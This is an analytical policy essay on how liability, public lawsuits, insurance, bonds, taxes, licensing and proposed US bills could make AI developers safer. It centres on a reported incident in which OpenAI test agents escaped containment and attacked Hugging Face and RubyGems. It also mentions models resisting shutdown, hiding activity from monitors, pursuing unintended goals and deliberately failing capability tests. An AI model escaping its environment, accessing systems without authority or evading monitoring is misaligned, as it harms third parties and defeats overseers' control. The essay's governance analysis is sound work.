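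0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Different victims may reveal different amounts about the larger danger. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $2 billion here. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages the developer's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve this victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the injuries. In the clinical trial, CP/CT is 1/100, so a victim whose EP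 equals the average gets $20 million and one whose EP is half the average gets $10 million.

One of the better objections is that a developer facing such awards might train its model never to lie to trial volunteers, without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people. That would remove the warning signs but leave the danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and says the formula should therefore give heavy weight to its last term, how closely each injury is linked to the catastrophe. This is a sensible correction, but a jury would have to estimate the link.

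N would be hard to estimate. Suppose Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for damages of this kind. If the July test had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the punitive award would be $10 million. If the chance were one in 1,000, the award would be $1 billion. Competent experts could easily disagree about the chance by a factor of 100.

Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate later, when it can see how the system failed. That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because his formula uses the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the developer made its decision. The experts may use the failure to choose which dangers to examine, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers were.

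A more basic limit is that many dangerous systems may never cause a smaller harm, one the developer could pay for, before they cause a catastrophe. If the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of causing such a harm, a $2 billion award would add only $200 million to the developer's expected costs. To charge the developer for the full risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, and larger awards eventually exceed what the developer can pay, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Weil concedes that liability works badly when these smaller harms are unlikely.

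Punitive damages also face legal barriers. They normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove against an AI developer. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award of 526 times the ordinary damages, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limit.

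*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that the awards would send developers a very noisy signal, since they would depend on which accidents happened and how juries judged them. Weil would like legislatures to set out the rules in advance, because developers change their behaviour when they expect to pay damages. Even with such rules, a developer that expects to avoid being sued will not change much.

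### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. A state can avoid some of the hurdles that stop private victims. Bonta does not have to show that California itself suffered a loss, and he has asked for penalties and court orders instead of compensation.

He also did not build the case around SB 53, whose definitions probably excluded the July attack from the duty to report. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two much older laws on its cover. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight, but tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could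 escape. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out.

California objects to the unauthorised access itself as well as to misleading statements, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the case rested only on the statements, a developer could protect itself by promising less.

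The other ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who relies on the internet and that this danger outweighs the social value of such tests. OpenAI could answer that developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and that the July attack affected few people. The state would presumably reply by citing the other incidents. For example, it alleges that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May and June. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

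Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier and required them to help pay for its removal from older homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California is the better state for a nuisance suit against an AI developer, but neither case involved software.

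The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room for 100 more that it may identify later. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control, and 80 violations would cost the two defendants $400,000 together. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face counted, they would owe $88 million, about half a day of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The total could be far higher if every misleading statement to every customer counted.

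California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained unfairly and give up any profits from the practices. This could remove the gain from a breach, as a well-designed fine would. But OpenAI earns nothing directly from an internal test, so the state would have to show how much the company gained by testing faster or more cheaply than it should have.

Much of the dispute concerns evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows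 about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In a longer reply in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

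Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator most wants. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. The lawsuit gives California a better way to settle the dispute over documents, because a judge can examine what OpenAI has withheld and order it to hand over more.

### What an injunction can do

The most important remedy California seeks may be an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants to force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments.

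Damages make a developer pay for harm but let it decide whether to take the risk, while an injunction can require it to take a precaution. In the judgment-proof example, the developer saved $1.1 billion a year by leaving out the $2 billion precaution. A court could order that precaution as long as the company could afford the $2 billion, even if it could never pay for a $1 trillion disaster. The court could also issue the order before the disaster, if the state had enough evidence of the danger. If the company disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court, and a judge could impose fines that grow until it obeys.

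A judge still has to know what to order. An order that only required monitoring might have changed nothing on 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring tool was already working. A useful order would have to specify details such as which alerts stop a test and who can restart it. The court could appoint a monitor to check that OpenAI obeyed, but only after ruling for California or finding its case strong enough to justify a temporary order, and California didn't file the suit until four months after the attack.

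Some private groups want to go much further. In a separate suit filed in California in November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but no damages. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and "must be stopped". Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law. But private plaintiffs, unlike an attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The groups could therefore lose before any judge considers whether the models are safe.

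## Can insurance, bonds and taxes make safety pay?

A court can order a precaution only after someone sues, while insurance, bonds and taxes change what a developer earns or pays before anything has gone wrong. If they are well designed, a developer that cares only about money will choose the safer course. But someone has to measure how risky the developer is, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

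### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes to people it has harmed. By itself, this makes the company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. But the insurer now has a reason to prevent accidents. It can charge riskier companies more, make them pay the first part of every claim, exclude some harms, inspect their operations, or refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular precaution.

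Suppose a developer's tests have a 2% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, all of it insured. The insurer expects to pay $40 million a year. Isolating the tests properly would cost $5 million and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected payment to $10 million. An insurer that can verify the isolation can lower the premium by up to $30 million, so the developer isolates the tests. If the insurer can't tell whether tests are properly isolated, it has to charge the same either way, and the developer saves $5 million by changing nothing.

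In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to older industries where insurers reduced risk. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. American car insurers set up an institute in 1959 that developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Kvist co-founded a start-up that insures AI, and Trout works there, so both have a commercial interest in the argument.

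Insurers have also failed to reduce harm, and sometimes they have made it easier to hide. A liability insurer loses money when a court holds its customer liable, not whenever the customer does harm. Destroying a record of negligence therefore reduces liability without preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide incriminating information after a breach. An insurer that did this would make it harder for an authority to enforce safety obligations.

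### When insurance reduces risk

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out two conditions for insurance to reduce harm despite moral hazard. The first is that companies take too little care without insurance, since otherwise an insurer has nothing to correct. Trout finds several reasons to expect this of frontier developers, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that mostly benefits rivals. Smaller developers may also be judgment-proof, meaning that they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, so liability deters them less.

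The second condition is that insurers work to reduce risk. They are more likely to do so when they have a few large customers, because a big policy justifies sending engineers to inspect. Specialised insurers do better than general ones. Competition can discourage this work, since insurers can win customers by underpricing risk and can copy their rivals' safety research. Trout also favours strict liability. Under negligence, courts compare a company with common industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can gain by keeping that standard low.

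Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record. The customers keep the savings from fewer accidents and have a reason to watch one another.

The studies Trout reviews suggest that insurance has reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but has done less to reduce frequent minor pollution and may sometimes have increased it. This gives some support for concentrating on catastrophes.

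Trout therefore compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. A weak version would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover each and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would buy it from a "captive", an insurer they own, which would have little reason to challenge them. A stronger version would apply only to the few frontier developers. It would require them to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from a financially strong insurer that was not a captive.

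Insurers probably wouldn't offer that much coverage. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects policies of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of the amount covered each year, and expects few or no offers much above $500 million. The government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if they didn't.

Even $2 billion of coverage is small compared with the worst harms. In the judgment-proof example, a $2 billion precaution would cut the developer's yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. With $2 billion of coverage, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected yearly payment from $20 million to $2 million, so even a perfectly informed insurer would offer a discount of only $18 million. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which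 would raise the discount to $180 million.

An insurer could go further and refuse to cover a developer that skipped the precaution, which would be a powerful threat if the developer could not legally operate without insurance. But a mutual owned by developers would be unlikely to impose a $2 billion cost on one of them to save itself $18 million. Compulsory insurance is better suited to enforcing cheap precautions against disasters that would cost a few billion dollars. Some of these precautions, such as isolating dangerous tests, should also make larger disasters less likely.

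### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power shows how much compulsory insurance can do. In the 1950s utility companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable cover, and insurers wouldn't provide it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up a system that now has two layers.

In the first, the owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as self-insurance by the industry. Each reactor's share can reach about $158 million, and 95 reactors take part, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in July 2025. The second layer therefore holds

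95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion.

With the first layer and a possible 5% surcharge, the total is a little over $16 billion.

If an accident causes $8.1 billion in damage, the site's own policy pays $500 million, and all reactor owners split the other $7.6 billion at $80 million per reactor. The owner at fault pays the same per reactor as everyone else, which weakens its incentive to be careful but gives the other owners a good reason to care how it runs its plant.

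Owners can't easily avoid paying. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, each owner must show every year that it could pay its share, for instance with a bond, a bank's letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or enough cash flow. If an owner doesn't pay, the Commission can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. The Commission can also suspend or revoke the licence of an owner whose cover is inadequate, a power that no authority has over an AI developer.

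Each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per accident, so after a large accident the whole industry would raise about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay in full.

A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the first layer. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants, and charges more for those it rates riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings broadly agree with the Commission's reports. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The government's leading study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

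The average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover, or 0.3% of the limit. Trout estimates that insuring AI would cost 20 to 33 times as much per dollar of cover. One reason for the difference is that a reactor's safety is much easier to inspect than a model's.

The scheme has never had to cover a very large claim. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone would cost 7.9 trillion yen, or about $70 billion. A similar bill in the United States would exceed the scheme's ceiling several times over, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

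Six AI companies would each have to promise $2.5 billion to provide a second layer of $15 billion. The six that signed the White House accord could probably afford it. But they might refuse to show their systems to rivals' engineers, and without that access they could not police one another as members of a mutual should.

### What insurers now cover

Developers can't currently buy much insurance against AI risks. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may not find cover for some AI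 liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

Insurers particularly fear many claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon says the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Ordinary insurance works because customers rarely have accidents at the same time, but thousands of businesses now rely on the same few models.

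Older policies often neither mention AI nor exclude it, so many companies may be covered for AI risks they haven't paid to insure. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has introduced optional exclusions for injury and property damage arising from generative AI (National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three versions). By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

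Excluding a harm from an insurance policy makes AI developers more careful only if they have enough money to fear paying for that harm themselves. An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the developer. Competition limits the use of exclusions, since Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

The new AI insurance policies also have gaps. Some cover only models the customer has declared, and only for their declared purpose. Others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out almost any frontier model. Neither kind would help much if an unreleased prototype escaped from a test.

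David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested another use for insurers. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Executives would then risk more by ignoring a warning, but they would also have a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

### A bond that rewards silence

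A bond is money that a company deposits, or gets a guarantor to promise, before it starts a risky activity. The company gets its deposit back if all goes well. The bond eases the judgment-proof problem up to its value, because the money is available even if the company goes bankrupt.

American coal companies post bonds before they dig, and regulators release the money as the companies restore the land. Inspectors can see whether the land has been restored. Texas introduced a similar requirement for oil and gas producers, and Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small producers' environmental record improved substantially, while most large producers were unaffected. Bonds might likewise affect small AI developers more than the largest ones.

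For AI, the obvious design is to return the bond after a year without a reported incident. Suppose a developer posts $500 million. Its tests have a 10% chance of causing an incident, and better containment would cut that to 2% for $20 million. If the authority always found out about incidents, containment would save the developer

(10% − 2%) × $500 million = $40 million,

so the developer would pay for it.

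If the authority learns of only 20% of unreported incidents, a developer that reports an incident loses $500 million, while one that stays silent expects to lose $100 million. The bond therefore gives developers a $400 million incentive to stay silent. It also no longer gives them a financial reason to invest in containment, which costs $20 million but now saves only 8% of $100 million, or $8 million.

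Doubling the bond doubles what a developer gains by hiding an incident, to $800 million. As with fines, a discount for reporting works better. With a $2 billion bond, the authority could keep $300 million if the developer reports an incident and the whole bond if it discovers one the developer hid. Hiding an incident has an expected cost of $400 million, so reporting would be cheaper. Containment would also be worth buying again, because it saves 8% of $300 million, or $24 million.

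This still depends on the 20% chance of discovery. If that chance fell to 10%, hiding an incident would cost only $200 million on average, and the developer would again stay silent. An authority that relied on bonds would therefore also need reports from victims and employees.

### Taxes on risk

A tax can charge a developer for risk before any harm occurs. The developer with a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster would owe $10 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. If it spent $2 billion on the precaution that cut the risk to 0.1%, its tax would fall to $1 billion. It would save $7 billion overall, even though it could never have paid for the disaster. Trout suggests a similar scheme, in which the government insures disasters too large for the market and charges premiums that reflect each developer's risk.

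However, the developer could save $9 billion just by persuading the tax office that its risk was already 0.1%. No current test of AI models could show whether that was true, and a developer with billions at stake would hire excellent experts to argue its case.

An authority could tax something easier to count, such as computing power or the number of users. That would discourage developers from doing as much of the risky activity, but it wouldn't reward them for doing it more carefully. The US fund for oil spills has this flaw because oil companies pay a fixed tax per barrel, however careful they are. Trout thinks such funds do nothing to reduce accidents and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

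### Subsidies and public contracts

Governments can also pay developers to be safer. A tax credit for safety research would help with Trout's concern that rivals capture much of the benefit of that research. But a developer could relabel ordinary work as safety research, since some work, such as making a model follow instructions, is both. The government would also be paying for research whether or not it made models safer.

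A government can attach conditions to its contracts, which a developer can accept or refuse. The money alone may not persuade a frontier developer to accept them. Anthropic's Defense Department contract was worth up to $200 million, about a day of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The dispute over that contract also showed that a government can use the same leverage to press a developer to be less cautious.

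Contracts do give the government a stronger remedy for lies. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the loss, and a whistleblower can receive a share. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity in federal contracts, and the former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. If a government contract included a safety promise, an AI developer's employees could earn a similar reward for exposing lies about it.

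### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces the liability of a company that meets a standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, for example, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity programme has a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have offered AI developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body certified their models.

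Suppose a developer expects to pay $300 million in damages, and a safe harbour would reduce that to $50 million. It will then spend up to $250 million to meet the standard. The public may gain if the standard requires serious containment, but if it requires only $5 million of paperwork, the developer gets the protection for that price and loses most of its reason to do anything more.

A developer also has $250 million at stake in the certifier's decision, so a certifier that it chose and paid would be under the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat. An authority could limit the damage by letting the protection expire after a year and withdrawing it from any developer that had hidden an incident.

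### When a rule changes somebody else's effort

All these instruments can apply to the developer that trains a model or to the companies that build products on it. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari studied this choice using game theory, which describes mathematically how each company responds to the other. One company develops a general-purpose AI model, and another adapts it for a particular market. Each decides how much to spend on safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

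They found that a weak rule aimed only at the second company can make the product less safe than no rule at all. As one of them explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a rule is weak if its minimum is no higher than the safety the companies would have reached anyway. Such a rule lets the developer do less, because it knows the other company must bring the product up to the minimum.

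For example, suppose the developer would normally add six units of safety and the second company four, for a total of ten. A rule then requires the second company to sell a product with at least eight. The developer cuts its contribution to three, and the second company adds five to comply. The second company now adds more safety than before, but the product's total has fallen from ten units to eight.

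Well-chosen minimums for both companies can reverse this, because each can invest knowing that the other must meet its own minimum. In some cases the product became safer and performed better, and both companies made more money. These results come from a model, not from real companies, so they can't show how often rules backfire. But they suggest that requiring hospitals or banks to insure the AI they use, while requiring nothing of the developer, could be a mistake.

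### If AI makes compliance cheap

Safety would also be more profitable if compliance cost less. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI systems will increasingly be able to do the work that regulation requires, such as testing other models for weaknesses, watching for incidents, filing reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators. Physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre, would still need people.

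Small penalties could be more effective if AI agents made compliance cheaper. If the expected penalty for skipping a risk assessment is $200,000 and the assessment costs $1 million, a developer that cares only about money will skip it. If an AI agent can do the assessment for $100,000, the same developer will comply. Cheaper compliance would also help small companies, which find fixed costs harder to bear.

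But much of what a developer gains by breaking a safety duty is time. An AI agent can write a report overnight, yet the developer still loses a month if unfavorable findings force it to hold back a model for that long. AI agents also make compliance easier to fake, since they can write a convincing safety plan for a company that has no intention of following it.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that using compliance tools properly could count as evidence of compliance. A developer might then offer its own model's account of the developer's conduct, so an authority would need to check the tool and have access to the records it worked from. They also want regulators to automate some of their work, which would help a small office read more of what developers send it.

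O'Keefe and Frazier's other main proposal is for legislatures to pass some rules now that would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both can accept this compromise. An outside body would have to decide when the tools were good enough. Otherwise developers could postpone a rule by saying their own models weren't ready to comply with it.

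## Can an authority stop a developer by licence or order?

Making compliance cheaper helps with a developer that would obey a rule if doing so cost less. Someone must be able to stop a developer that wants to go ahead anyway. A legislature can require an authority's approval before an activity begins, or it can allow the activity and give an authority the power to halt it. Members of Congress have proposed both approaches for frontier AI, but none of their bills had become law as of early December 2026.

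### Who gains from delay

Requiring a developer to get permission before it releases a model gives it a reason to hand over evidence quickly, because every week in which the authority lacks staff or information delays the release and costs the developer money. A developer that may release unless someone objects benefits from those shortages instead.

Suppose ten developers each want to release a model, and one of the models is dangerous. The authority's tests show that six models are safe but are inconclusive for the other four, including the dangerous one. If the authority needs evidence of danger to halt a release, all ten models are released. Requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release would keep the dangerous model off the market, along with three safe ones.

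A halt order also has to come in time. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the law had required it to tell an authority within 72 hours, its report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion. An order to stop the test would have been useless by then.

American drug law shows why it matters whether a company can sell a product when the regulator has not acted. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period.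 In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. Congress then changed the law so that a new drug needed the FDA's approval before it could be sold.

Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the company had already sent tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as an experiment, and some of their patients had children with birth defects. The reforms that followed therefore gave the FDA control over human trials as well as sales.

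### Licences that expire in the developer's favour

The American AI Security Act, a current bill introduced in November 2026, has the same weakness as the 1938 law. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline.

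The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in a proposed federal framework that would require evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

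Deadlines protect developers from an authority that never decides. But if the review period starts when the developer applies, the developer can use it up by answering questions slowly. A legislature could avoid this by starting the period only once reviewers have everything they asked for, which is roughly how Kelsey used the 60 days.

### Halts without a law written for them

The US government has already stopped releases without a licensing law. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review and stated that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing. That month the government imposed export controls that made Anthropic remove public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.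 By August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

These cases show that a government can take a model away from the public when the developer obeys, as both developers did. They are little evidence of what would happen if a developer refused. The export controls also concerned access by foreign nationals, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, and such a rule does not stop a developer's American staff from using a model internally.

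Nobody outside the government could tell what Anthropic had to do to get the controls on its models lifted. The Commerce Department lifted them at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Five Democratic senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models that Washington could not suddenly withdraw. A government could also use such a vague power to punish a developer it disliked, and Anthropic had been in an open dispute with the Defense Department only months earlier.

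### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines outside assessors with a power to halt but does not require approval before release. The July text puts the heaviest duties on developers that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

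Each of these developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for internal use, whereas auditors under Illinois's law only check whether a developer has followed its own plan. The assessor would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not withhold a bad result. The developer would still choose its assessor, but the department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, which the auditors in Gujarat lacked under the old system.

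A developer that refused to let the assessor see its records would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order access. The bill is much weaker against a developer that cooperates with the assessment and then ignores the advice. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it is doing about the recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill doesn't clearly penalise a developer whose response is inadequate, though the department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

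Beyond that, the authority's main power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power goes further than the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market, and it could have covered a test like the one in July. An assessor that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act.

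The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on these orders. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue after that only if the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Wilful disobedience would also be a crime, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

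The order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer break it. A cloud company that kept running a suspended model might therefore be breaking the law too, so the authority could pursue that company if the developer refused to comply.

The bill is less clear about when the Secretary could use the power. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and uses the same thresholds of casualties and damage as California's SB 53. A government lawyer could argue that a risk is present as soon as a developer runs a dangerous test badly, even if a disaster is unlikely soon. A developer would say that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be close. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent assessors, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

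The emergency power also has a possibly unintended gap. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the department could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so the Secretary could not have suspended those models under this bill, however dangerous they were. The bill would also have made these emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

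Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision keeps independent assessors and a power to block dangerous models, and no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do more to expose a weak safety plan than to get it replaced.

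### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. If the developer refused to cooperate, the authority would not have to prove the model dangerous, because releasing it without approval would already be unlawful. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

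The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

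Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these evaluators would not need the developer's invitation. The developer could still keep them out of a project or a meeting, but they would know, and the authority could treat the exclusion as a reason to refuse approval.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, Hugging Face might have been able to recover its costs without showing that OpenAI had been careless.

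Unlike the other bills, the draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. It could cap growth in capabilities or in the inputs used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A cap on inputs would be easier to enforce because an inspector can compare a developer's use of computing power with its electricity bills and its suppliers' records. A cap on capabilities needs a test that the model can't deliberately fail. But input caps miss improvements from better methods, so a developer could comply and still progress faster than the authority intended.

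Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028. The emergency halting power would apply almost immediately, so until then the authority could stop a model but would have few of the evaluators it needed to know when to do so.

### A kill switch that the developer operates

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models. Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and that an authority should restrict a model first and shut it down only if nothing less will work.

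Lieu describes the power as applying to a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would qualify if a model had resisted a shutdown, hidden what it was doing from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody had been hurt.

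But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's definition requires red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, to take place in a controlled environment. The July test stopped being controlled when the agents got out, so the government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill also covers only companies that offer such technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and it isn't clear that it covers those companies' unreleased prototypes.

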